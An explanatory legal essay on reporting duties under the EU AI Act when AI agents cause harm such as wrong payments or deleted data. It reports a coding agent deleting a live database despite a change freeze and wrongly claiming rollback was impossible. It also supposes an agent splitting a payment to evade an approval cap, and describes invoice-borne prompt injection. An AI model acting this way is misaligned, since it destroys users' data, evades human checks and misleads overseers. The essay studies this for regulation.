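# When harmful actions by AI agents count as serious incidents under the EU AI Act

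## Which AI agents the reporting duty covers, and from when

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It obliges certain companies to report "serious incidents" to public authorities. These are incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four listed kinds of harm. The Act's drafters did not have AI agents in mind. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as browsers, payment services or databases, with little human direction. If a sales team asks such an agent to remove duplicate customer records and it deletes the whole customer database, must anyone report this?

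Whether an AI agent's harmful action must be reported depends first on what kind of product the agent is, and then on how much harm it did. The Act has two reporting channels. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems report to the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, in the country where the incident occurred. A 2026 amendment redirects some of these reports to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Under Article 55(1)(c), providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the most capable general models, report to the AI Office. If an agent falls outside Article 73 and runs on a model outside Article 55, the Act does not require a report, however much harm the agent did.

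The definitions printed with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* describe a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The company whose database disappeared is therefore a deployer, but a person whose shopping agent orders the wrong sofa for their home is not. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". A general-purpose AI model is the component underlying such a system, typically a large language model, and can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

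The Act does not define an agent. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a study of agent providers' compliance obligations, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) went through the Act's definition of an AI system clause by clause and concluded that an agent meets every element. They also stress that when an agent is built on another company's model, the Act regulates two things, the model and the system. In the example, a laboratory may have supplied the model, a software firm may have built the sales agent on it, and the sales team's employer uses the agent. The laboratory can owe reports only under Article 55, and the software firm only under Article 73.

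The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and called the 2026 amendment below, has since added the words "Agentic AI" to the law. They appear in a new Annex XIV, which lists codes for the technologies an outside testing body is competent to assess. This entry does not make agents high-risk, because only Article 6 can classify an AI system that way.

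### How an agent becomes high-risk

Article 6 sets out two routes by which an AI system can be high-risk. The first, Article 6(1), covers systems that are safety components of products regulated by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, or are such products themselves. The product must also require a conformity assessment by a third party. Annex I includes the laws on medical devices, lifts and toys. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems used solely for convenience, automation or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that adjusts the settings of a hospital ventilator could be high-risk on this route, while one that books the clinic's appointments would not be. Article 73 does not apply to cars, aircraft or, since the amendment, machinery, which are covered by Section B of Annex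 I. The laws of those sectors apply instead.

Most agents that become high-risk will do so through the second route, Article 6(2) with Annex III. The annex lists particular uses in eight areas: education and training, work and hiring, essential public and private services, critical infrastructure such as power grids, biometrics, policing, migration and border control, and the courts together with democratic processes such as elections. An agent becomes high-risk on this route by carrying out a listed use, not merely by working in a bank or a personnel department.

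A system with a listed use is exempt from high-risk classification under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, it must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of something a person has already done, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. But a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate such things as their work performance, reliability or economic situation. An agent that ranks job applicants cannot use the exemption, though one that only finds a free hour for interviews probably can. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, and authorities can ask to see the documentation.

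Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The instructions, advertising and technical documentation are the evidence of that purpose. The agent's behaviour during the incident does not affect the classification. Requiring human approval before each step does not change it either, because human involvement cannot alter the purpose for which a provider intends a system, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines.

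### Four agents against the list

| Agent | What it does | Entry in Annex III | Within Article 73? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys software | Usually none | Usually no |
| Shopping and payment | Compares offers, orders and pays | Usually none | Usually no |
| Recruitment | Screens and ranks job applicants | Point 4(a), employment | Yes |
| Credit scoring | Assesses whether a person can repay a loan | Point 5(b), essential services | Yes |

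The lower half of the table is uncontroversial. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as standard examples of high-risk uses. Both involve profiling, so the exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply.

Annex III selects uses that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, which in practice means decisions about people and the safety of infrastructure. It does not classify software by what it can do to files, servers or bank accounts. Nannini and colleagues sorted common agents by their concrete actions and reached much the same division. For a coding agent they list the transparency rules of Article 50 and, where its code ends up in digital products, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but no entry in Annex III. They note that a draft cybersecurity standard flags open-ended code execution as a risk. That risk affects how the agent should be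 secured but does not make it high-risk. In their scheme, an accounting agent that checks invoices and triggers payments becomes high-risk only if it also judges creditworthiness, and a customer service agent that issues refunds does so only if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions.

Article 73 therefore covers a recruitment agent that unlawfully filters out older applicants, but not a coding agent that wipes a company's servers or a payment agent that empties the company's account, however large the loss.

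Annex III includes safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so an agent that a provider sells to keep a power grid within safe limits may be high-risk even though it mostly runs code. A shopping agent that checks whether its user can afford to pay in instalments comes close to credit scoring, which point 5(b) covers. That point applies only to natural persons and excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so it doesn't cover agents that rate companies or block suspicious payments.

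Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal profile depends on its domain, its external actions and whose rights it affects, and that a provider should begin with a full inventory of those actions. This is sensible advice for the many EU laws they survey, but the inventory matters less for Article 73. Having many dangerous permissions does not make an agent high-risk if its intended purpose is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The sales agent in the opening example is not high-risk because it is sold as a sales agent.

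### Agents sold for any purpose

The makers of many office agents advertise them for email, spreadsheets, research and any other task the customer wants done. Such an agent can rank job applicants if someone asks it to. It is disputed whether this ability makes it high-risk from the day it goes on sale or only once someone uses it to rank applicants.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation on 19 May 2026, lean towards the first answer. They consider all of a provider's materials together: instructions, contracts, terms of service, advertising and technical documentation. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", in particular where such uses are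 feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough to avoid this if the provider's examples or product positioning promote that use. On this view, a company that advertises an agent "for every task in your office" and never mentions hiring has put a high-risk system on the market.

The part of the guidelines containing this rule does not mention agents by name. The consultancy Management Solutions writes in *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* that the full set also addresses "complex or agentic systems", reportedly by judging a chain of cooperating agents as a single system. If so, a provider could not take a hiring tool out of Annex III by splitting the work among several agents so that none makes the decision alone.

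The Act's text supports the second answer fairly well. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", and the Act treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as a separate concept. Under Article 25(1), anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk, takes over the provider's obligations. The article expressly includes general-purpose AI systems, which implies that they can initially fall outside the high-risk class. It would have little effect on them if being capable of a listed use were enough to make a system high-risk.

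The two readings conflict mainly when the provider doesn't say whether the agent is meant for recruitment. The agent is high-risk on both readings if the provider promotes it for recruitment, and on neither if the provider genuinely excludes recruitment in all its materials. A customer who uses the agent for recruitment despite that exclusion may become the provider in the original provider's place. When the provider says nothing, the Commission's reading stretches the definition by treating foreseeable use as intended use, though it also removes an incentive to keep product descriptions vague. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Commission notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

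Article 73(1) requires the provider of a high-risk system to report "any serious incident" and does not require the incident to arise from the high-risk use. If the agent that deleted the customer database was a general office agent with no stated limits, Article 73 applies to its provider on the Commission's reading, because the same product could have been used to sort CVs. If the brochure had clearly ruled out that use, Article 73 would not cover the deletion.

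Providers had little official help with such questions when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, a month before the draft guidelines. The AI Office had published nothing specific to agents, and the Commission's help desk for the Act called its own considerations about them "only preliminary".

### When the duty starts

Under Article 113, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules in the 2026 amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

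The reporting duty in Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the amendment's new dates cover Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which appears in none of the exceptions, so it follows the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The law-firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that every provision not already in force began to apply on that date unless the amendment postponed it.

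Official and private trackers disagree about when the reporting duty starts. Digital Policy Alert, in *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, lists the duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of systems under Section A of Annex I. It describes this as bringing the duty forward, because the old Article 113 delayed Article 6(1) together with "the corresponding obligations", which included Article 73, whereas the new wording names only the three sections of Chapter III. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, instead gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the starting dates for incident reporting too.

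The bank's answer is the better one in practice, even if its dates do not match the wording of Article 113. Article 73 binds providers of high-risk AI systems. Only Article 6 makes a system high-risk, and it belongs to Section 1 of Chapter III, so no system can be classified as high-risk until that section applies in December 2027. Even if providers could use Article 6 to identify high-risk systems before then, the amended Article 111(2) exempts systems placed on the market before the high-risk rules start from the whole Regulation except the prohibited practices in Article 5, unless their design changes significantly after that start. This exemption covers every such system on sale today.

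Two further deadlines in the amendment suggest the same reading. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on the post-market monitoring plan required by Article 72, which is in Chapter IX with Article 73. That date would be strange if the duty had already applied for a year. For machinery, the Commission must add an equivalent of Article 73 to the sector's own law by 2 August 2028, a date chosen to match the start of the high-risk rules. No court has ruled on the point, but a provider whose recruitment agent causes harm in December 2026 has strong grounds for arguing that it owes no report under Article 73.

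Under Article 111(2), a recruitment agent first sold in 2026 can remain outside the high-risk rules, and so outside Article 73, even after December 2027, provided its design stays the same. This exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model reached the EU market, and it also covers later copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

How much this protects agents is hard to predict because their makers revise them constantly. Recital 177 of the 2024 Act treats a significant change as equivalent to a "substantial modification", which is broadly a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Replacing the underlying model might well qualify, while adding a payment tool might not. Nannini and colleagues identify this boundary as particularly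 difficult for agents, whose behaviour can drift in use without anyone releasing a new version.

The other reporting duty, in Article 55, has applied since 2 August 2025 with the rest of Chapter V, which the amendment did not postpone. Until December 2027, any report under the Act about the deletion of the customer database will therefore almost certainly come from the company behind the model.

Guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft, with a reporting template, on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. Its notice, the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), still gave August 2026 as the start of the duty. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from that date, but in August 2026 Latvijas Banka still listed both the incident guidance and the classification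 guidelines as drafts. The Commission's most detailed account of what counts as a serious incident was therefore still a consultation text at that point, written before the amendment changed the dates.

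## Whether an unauthorised payment or a data deletion is a serious incident

Suppose that an agent is high-risk and that Article 73 binds its provider. Whether the provider must report a wrong payment or a deleted database then depends on whether the event led, directly or indirectly, to one of the four harms in Article 3(49):

- (a) someone's death or serious harm to their health;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure that is both "serious and irreversible";
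- (c) an infringement of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights";
- (d) serious harm to property or to the environment.

The list mentions neither money nor data, and the Act sets no thresholds for "serious". The main official guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* of September 2025. It is a draft, so the tests below may change.

The definition's opening words, "incident or malfunctioning", cover almost anything an agent could do wrong. The European Commission's draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. It advises against strictly separating the two. Its examples include misclassifications, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour", which clearly covers an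 agent that pays a stranger or deletes a database table it was meant to tidy.

Whether a malfunction must be reported depends on the harm it causes. If an agent schedules a payment to the wrong person and a clerk cancels it in time, the agent has malfunctioned, but its provider does not have to report it. The OECD, whose incident framework the Commission wants to match, calls an event that could have caused harm an "AI hazard" rather than an incident.

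An agent that handles payments or records will rarely injure anyone directly, but it can do so indirectly. The draft's list of serious health harms includes life-threatening illness, hospitalisation, a longer hospital stay and psychological illness that prevents normal daily life. If an agent deletes a patient's allergy record and the patient later needs hospital treatment for a reaction to penicillin, that is a serious incident. For environmental harm, the draft relies on EU directives, which, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems.

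### A payment of €40,000 to the wrong account

Suppose a lender uses an AI agent to assess applicants' creditworthiness, which makes the agent high-risk, and to pay out approved loans. The agent sends €40,000 to a stranger's account. The payment injures nobody and disrupts no infrastructure, so the provider has to decide whether it seriously harmed the lender's property.

Under the European Commission's draft, damage to property is serious if it leaves the property unusable for its intended purpose. The cost of repair or the loss in value "should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price", but it is not decisive. Other factors are the permanence of the damage, its effect on people's livelihoods, its knock-on effects and the cultural or historical significance of the property. According to a footnote, seriousness should generally reflect the scale, scope and monetary value of the harm.

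These tests suit physical objects. The floor is €40,000 for a hospital scanner bought for €800,000 and €30 for a €600 laptop. Money has no purchase price, and if the transferred sum is used instead, any misdirected payment is a 100% loss, even one of €4. The result then depends on how much is recovered. If the lender's agent misdirects €40,000 and €38,500 is recovered, the loss is 3.75%, which is below the 5% floor. If only €30,000 is recovered, the loss is 25%, which is above it.

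It is doubtful, though, that money in an account counts as "property" here. EU legislators tend to name financial loss when they want to cover it. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services, counts an incident as significant if it causes severe operational disruption or "financial loss for the entity concerned". The draft guidance cites that provision but adopts only the part about disruption. The 2024 Product Liability Directive likewise covers damage to property but not purely economic loss. However, Article 17 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, and the Court of Justice has extended that protection to rights with an asset value, which could include a bank balance. The draft's livelihood factor also fits the loss of a family's house deposit fairly well.

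The narrow reading is stronger for the lender's €40,000 transfer, because the transfer did not damage or destroy anything and the draft gives no example of a purely financial loss. But that reading leaves out the most typical harm that a payment agent can do. A provider whose agent empties a household's savings would be prudent to report it anyway, because an authority could reject the narrow reading on the basis of the livelihood factor.

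If the provider of an Annex III system is already subject to EU laws with equivalent reporting duties, Article 73(9) requires it to report only fundamental-rights infringements. The draft counts the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms to report major IT incidents, as one of these laws. A lender that built the agent itself would therefore not have to report the lost money under Article 73, even if money counted as property. A software firm that sells the agent to lenders is usually not a financial firm, so it still seems to have the full reporting duty under the wording of Article 73(9).

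The Commission's draft guidance blurs this difference by referring to AI systems that "are considered financial entities", although an AI system cannot be a financial entity. AFME, the association of banks and brokers active in Europe's financial markets, asks the Commission in its *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) to write "ICT systems deployed by financial entities" instead. That wording would correct the error but also extend the exemption to agents that banks buy from outside firms.

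Even an exempt lender must report discrimination by its agent. The draft's example is a model that uses postcodes and so rejects loan applicants from mainly minority neighbourhoods.

### Deleted records

Suppose a recruitment agent deletes an employer's applicant database, which cost €300,000 to build. Engineers restore it from the previous night's backup for €9,000. That is 3% of the cost of building it, so the harm is below the 5% floor. The harm would probably not be serious even if the restoration had cost €30,000, because the employer can use the database again.

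The employer has a better argument if the backup fails, because the database is then useless and the loss is permanent, and both features matter under the draft. The word "property" is again an obstacle. The Product Liability Directive lists the destruction of data separately from damage to property, which suggests that EU law does not automatically treat one as the other. The employer also never paid a purchase price for the database, although the cost of building it is a sensible substitute.

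The harm from a deletion depends largely on whether the data can be restored from a backup. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his own public account, the agent deleted the live database even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The agent's messages stated that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

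Annex III does not normally cover a coding agent like Replit's. If the agent had been high-risk, Replit still would not have had to report the deletion, because it was unexpected behaviour without serious harm. A provider that trusted the agent's messages would have reported a permanent loss that never occurred, so providers should test the backups to establish whether a loss is irreversible.

Patient records are different because the draft names them. Imagine an agent that sorts emergency patients by urgency, a use listed in Annex III, and that erases a hospital's records. Point (b) then raises three issues:

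- **Critical infrastructure.** The hospital's record system must be necessary for providing an essential service. A large emergency hospital should pass this test easily, while a cosmetic surgery clinic may not.
- **Seriousness.** The European Commission's examples are an imminent threat to life or physical safety, the destruction of key infrastructure and "disruption in social and economic activities". The last of these is very broad.
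- **Irreversibility.** The draft includes the loss of patient data, civil registries or financial transactions that nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct.

If the hospital permanently loses 12,000 records, the incident is almost certainly serious. If it reconstructs 11,000 of them from laboratories and family doctors, it is less clear whether the incident is serious, because the draft gives no minimum number or share of records lost. A three-day outage followed by a full recovery is not irreversible, but the provider must still report any serious harm to a patient's health under point (a).

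Point (b) also triggers reporting for fewer agents than its wording suggests. The European Commission notes that the infrastructure sectors in Annex III, such as electricity and water, already have reporting duties under NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. It concludes that providers of high-risk systems in those sectors need to report only fundamental-rights infringements under the AI Act. On that reading, an agent that wrecks a substation would cause a serious incident that its provider need not report under Article 73.

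Elsewhere, the draft explains how an incident reported under NIS2 can also be a serious incident under the Act. The two passages are compatible, but together they leave few incidents to report under point (b). The incident in the hospital example must still be reported unless the agent is a medical device, because Article 73(10) also limits reports on medical devices to fundamental rights infringements.

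### Personal data and the "large scale" test

The applicant database also contains personal data. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the accidental loss of such data is a breach of security and carries its own notification duty. Point (c) of Article 3(49), by contrast, requires the infringement of an obligation. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that unauthorised access to data does not by itself prove that a company's protective measures were inadequate, and the same reasoning should apply to a deletion. But an employer that kept no backup probably infringed Article 32 of the GDPR, which calls for the ability to restore personal data after an incident.

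Read literally, point (c) would make that infringement a serious incident even if the agent had deleted only one applicant's file, because it doesn't require the infringement to be serious. The European Commission rejects this reading and would require reports only of infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", since authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. All three of its examples concern discrimination: a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit system that excludes people with certain names or addresses, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of a different ethnic background.

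On this test, the loss of 300 applicants' files probably does not count, while the loss of two million from a national job portal probably does. The draft gives no criterion for the cases in between. AFME objects that the draft refers to large-scale infringements in one place but seems to include single incidents in others. The objection is fair, because one of the draft's examples of indirect harm is a single person wrongly refused a loan.

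The Commission's reading is practical, but a court might not accept it. Points (a), (b) and (d) contain a qualifier that point (c) lacks, and the OECD's otherwise similar definition of a serious AI incident requires a "serious" violation of rights. The draft also describes Article 73 as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. If a recruitment agent rejects its first 50 older applicants because of their age, those rejections are an early sign of such a pattern, but the large-scale test would let the provider wait to report them.

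### What counts as the cause

A provider must report once it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. Under the European Commission's draft, the link exists if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or would probably not, have occurred without the incident or malfunction. AFME finds the combination of probable and indirect causes confusing without numbers. The draft does contain a rough standard, though, which is whether the harm would more probably than not have been avoided.

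In all of the draft's examples of indirect harm, a person acts on the AI system's output. A doctor relies on a wrong image analysis, or an employer considers only the applicants who passed the software's screening. Agents often act without that person. The lender's agent made the transfer itself, so the link to the loss is shorter and easier to prove than in the Commission's examples.

Paragraph 14 of the draft then limits causation to cases in which someone uses the system for its intended purpose or misuses it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. Article 3(49) contains no such limit, so a court could disagree with the draft on this point too.

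Most cases of an agent exceeding its instructions pass this test. Suppose the lender caps each payment at €5,000 and requires human approval above that, and the agent sends the €40,000 in eight payments of €5,000. The lender used the agent as intended, and the agent departed from its instructions. The case still passes if the lender should also have set a daily limit, because customers often give software more access than it needs. That makes the mistake foreseeable, and paragraph 14 excludes only unexpected errors. The provider has a stronger argument if the lender deliberately disabled a safeguard that the provider's instructions required it to keep.

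The agent may also have followed an instruction that an outsider planted. For example, a fraudster could hide text in an invoice to make any AI system that reads it pay a different account, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. The fraudster and the agent's failure to treat the invoice only as data both caused the loss, and the draft's test does not require a single cause. The fraudster is not a user of the system, so the provider cannot rely on paragraph 14. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, so an agent that follows the hidden instruction has malfunctioned in a way the Act anticipates. It is still doubtful whether the loss is harm to property.

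### When two agents cause the harm

The "without it" test works well for two agents if both had to malfunction for the harm to occur. If one agent deletes a hospital's live records and another deletes the only backup, the loss is permanent only because both deletions happened. Both malfunctions are therefore causes, and both providers must report.

The test fails when either agent alone would have caused the harm. For example, two agents from different providers might send a command to erase the same archive at the same moment. Without either one of the commands, the other would still have erased the archive, so neither malfunction counts as a cause and nobody has to report the deletion. The phrase "in its concrete form" helps only if one command arrived earlier, even by a second, because that command then caused this particular deletion.

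Lawyers know this problem from cases in which two fires merge and burn down a house. The *Principles of European Tort Law*, a model text by legal scholars, treats each activity as a cause if each alone would have caused the damage at the same time. Adding one sentence to that effect would fix the Commission's draft. In practice, each provider would probably find its own agent's command in the logs and see a reasonable likelihood of a causal link before learning about the other agent.

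Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) propose a much larger change in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, a Tech Policy Press article that draws on their response to the Commission's consultation. They want the guidance to recognise unexpected behaviour arising from interaction between systems, and to cover cumulative, systemic and non-physical harm. They argue that the draft assumes one system and one occurrence behind each incident, whereas serious harm can emerge from many systems reacting to each other. Their examples include German fuel-pricing algorithms that pushed prices up without any agreement and the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out nearly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes.

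The criticism is partly overstated. Article 3(49) does not require a single system or a single event, and a footnote in the draft quotes the OECD's definition of an incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events". The Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse also mentions interaction with other AI systems. Guidance could not cover many of the examples anyway, because only an amendment of the Act could add new uses or new kinds of harm. Annex III does not list fuel pricing or securities trading, and higher prices are a financial loss.

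Fernández Ashman and colleagues are right about incidents in which no agent misbehaves. Imagine that a job portal's agent ranks applicants and an employer's agent screens those near the top. Each lets older applicants through at 85% of the rate for younger ones, which its provider's documentation treats as acceptable. Together they let older applicants through at about 72% of the rate for younger ones (0.85 × 0.85). Both systems are high-risk and the combined result may well be unlawful discrimination, yet each performed as its documentation stated. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and it is hard to say which provider had one. Fernández Ashman and colleagues' proposed wording on interaction would cover this case, though neither provider would see the combined figure unless the portal and the employer shared their data.

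### Disagreement over the threshold

Industry's main worry is that companies will have to report too much. BSA's *EU* (2025), a statement by the trade association of business software companies, asks the Commission to concentrate on "genuinely serious harms" and warns of a noisy system if companies must report "every time an AI model hiccups". The draft does not require that. It lists temporary downtime as an incident, but says the Act does not require companies to report incidents that are not serious. BSA's examples of serious harm are danger to health or safety, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious infringements of fundamental rights. They do not include damage to property, the category under which most unauthorised payments and data deletions would have to qualify as serious.

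The complaint about vagueness is better founded. *AI Act Incident Notification*, a 2024 article, already questioned how the threshold for a serious incident could be assessed uniformly. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of terms that the Act leaves undefined or describes only loosely. AFME accepts the draft's examples of serious and irreversible disruption to infrastructure, but would like objective criteria for large-scale infringements of rights and cites the 5% threshold for property as a model.

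A threshold based on a percentage of the damaged property's price is easy to calculate, but it ignores what the loss means to the owner. The equivalent for fundamental rights would be a percentage of the people a system assesses. An agent that wrongly rejected 4% of five million benefit claimants would stay below a 5% threshold while harming 200,000 people. A threshold based on a fixed number of people would avoid this problem, but it could exempt a small employer's agent that rejected every woman who applied.

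## Who must report, to whom and how fast

Suppose a French supermarket chain screens job applicants with an AI agent that a German software firm launched in January 2028, after the high-risk rules for such systems take effect. On Monday 6 March 2028, the chain's personnel department finds that the agent has rejected almost every applicant over 50, about 9,000 people. Discrimination on that scale would probably be a serious incident even on the Commission's narrow reading. The software firm is the provider, which is responsible for reporting under Article 73. But the supermarket chain, as the deployer, has to act first because it found the problem.

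### The first days

A deployer must monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer that has identified a serious incident to "immediately inform first the provider", then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. Under the Commission's draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours, so the supermarket has until Tuesday. If the supermarket has reason to believe that normal use of the agent endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also stop using the agent.

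Once a causal link is likely, the provider must report immediately, and Article 73 sets outer limits:

- **15 days** for most serious incidents.
- **10 days** if someone has died. In that case the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause.
- **Two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement".

A widespread infringement is, broadly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. One form is the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three member states at once. Under the Commission's draft, the breach must also be a serious incident. Agents sold online could easily meet this test, because one faulty update reaches every customer. If shops in Spain and Italy run the same version and it rejects older applicants there too, the software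 firm may have two days to report instead of 15. Of the two companies, only the software firm can know this, not the supermarket. Equal treatment in hiring may not count as a "collective interest", since the draft's examples are the environment, public health and democratic institutions.

It is also unclear whose discovery starts the reporting period. The text of Article 73(2) on artificialintelligenceact.eu counts the 15 days from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. The better reading is that the deployer's knowledge counts only when the deployer reports in the provider's place, because a provider cannot report an incident it has not heard of. A cautious provider would still count from the deployer's discovery. If the supermarket tells the firm on Tuesday, the firm's deadline would then be 21 March instead of 22 March. Under a two-day limit, the provider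 could lose half its time.

If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead. Under the draft, a provider counts as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. A hospital that takes 24 hours to contact the provider and waits another 24 for an answer has used up a two-day limit before its own duty to report begins, so it should write its report while it waits.

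The provider reports to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred or, if it does not know the location, where the deployer has its business. If an agent running on an Irish server rejects a Belgian applicant for a job in France, one could argue that the incident occurred in any of the three countries. The provider could reasonably start with the French authority and name the other two countries in its report.

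### Investigating without spoiling the evidence

Under Article 73(5), the provider may submit an incomplete first report and then a complete one, for which there is no set deadline. Meanwhile, it must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission would count software updates, configuration changes, edits to log files and the disabling of monitoring tools as possible alterations.

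An agent's behaviour depends on its model version, written instructions, stored memory and access to tools. If the software firm changes any of these, it may not be able to reproduce the rejections. The supermarket can simply stop using the agent while the firm saves a copy of the full configuration and informs the authority before repairing anything.

If an agent is still deleting records, someone must revoke its access at once. This should be lawful, especially if the logs survive, because Article 73(6) restricts investigations rather than emergency measures. However, the draft guidance describes alterations broadly and makes no exception for emergencies, and the final version should add one.

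The provider must cooperate with the authorities, and under the draft this includes answering them within 24 hours. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification. It must also notify the Commission immediately and, in a case like the supermarket's, inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

### Who holds the evidence

The provider must explain the incident to the authorities, but the supermarket decided which databases the agent could read and whether a person reviewed its rejections. The software firm wrote the agent's instructions, and a third company may run the underlying model. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) argues that agents don't fit neatly into either the high-risk or the model category, and that much of their risk depends on deployment choices.

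Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, another CERRE paper, that a provider using a model through an online interface typically cannot see the logs generated on the model company's side. Article 73 obliges the provider to cooperate with the authorities but does not oblige the model company to help the provider investigate. Any such duty has to come from Article 25(4), which requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and assistance the provider needs.

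A provider can feasibly make a written agreement with a model company, but not with every website an agent may consult. The website's operator may not know that a high-risk system is using its service. Schnurr would therefore limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider for the system. This is practical, but it leaves the provider without help when an outside service caused the failure. It would also suit large suppliers, and Microsoft and Apple were among the companies that gave the project support or input. Schnurr concedes that voluntary cooperation may break down after a serious incident, and suggests that contracts alone may not be enough.

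If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office to enforce access, a remedy that providers lack. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant. This helps the investigation but is too slow for a report due in 15 days.

Providers should have some of the evidence before an incident occurs. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 72*, they must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime and, where relevant, analyse its interaction with other AI systems.

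CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that connects systems from four vendors. One system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. An update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system's vendor tested it with the old estimates, so its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed that system. Article 72 requires the alarm system's provider to look for such effects, but the provider may not know about the update because the Act has few rules on how companies should tell each other about changes.

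According to the recitals of the 2026 amendment (Council of the EU, 2026), the template in the Commission's forthcoming guidance on monitoring plans will be voluntary, so that providers can adapt their monitoring to their own organisation. The original Act provided for a binding template.

### When the deployer becomes the provider

The supermarket would have to file the Article 73 report itself if it had become the provider. Under *Article 25* (European Commission), a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

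The third way is the most likely with general-purpose agents. In one of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general AI system and builds a tool on it that turns a job description and a batch of CVs into a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even if it never modifies the underlying model.

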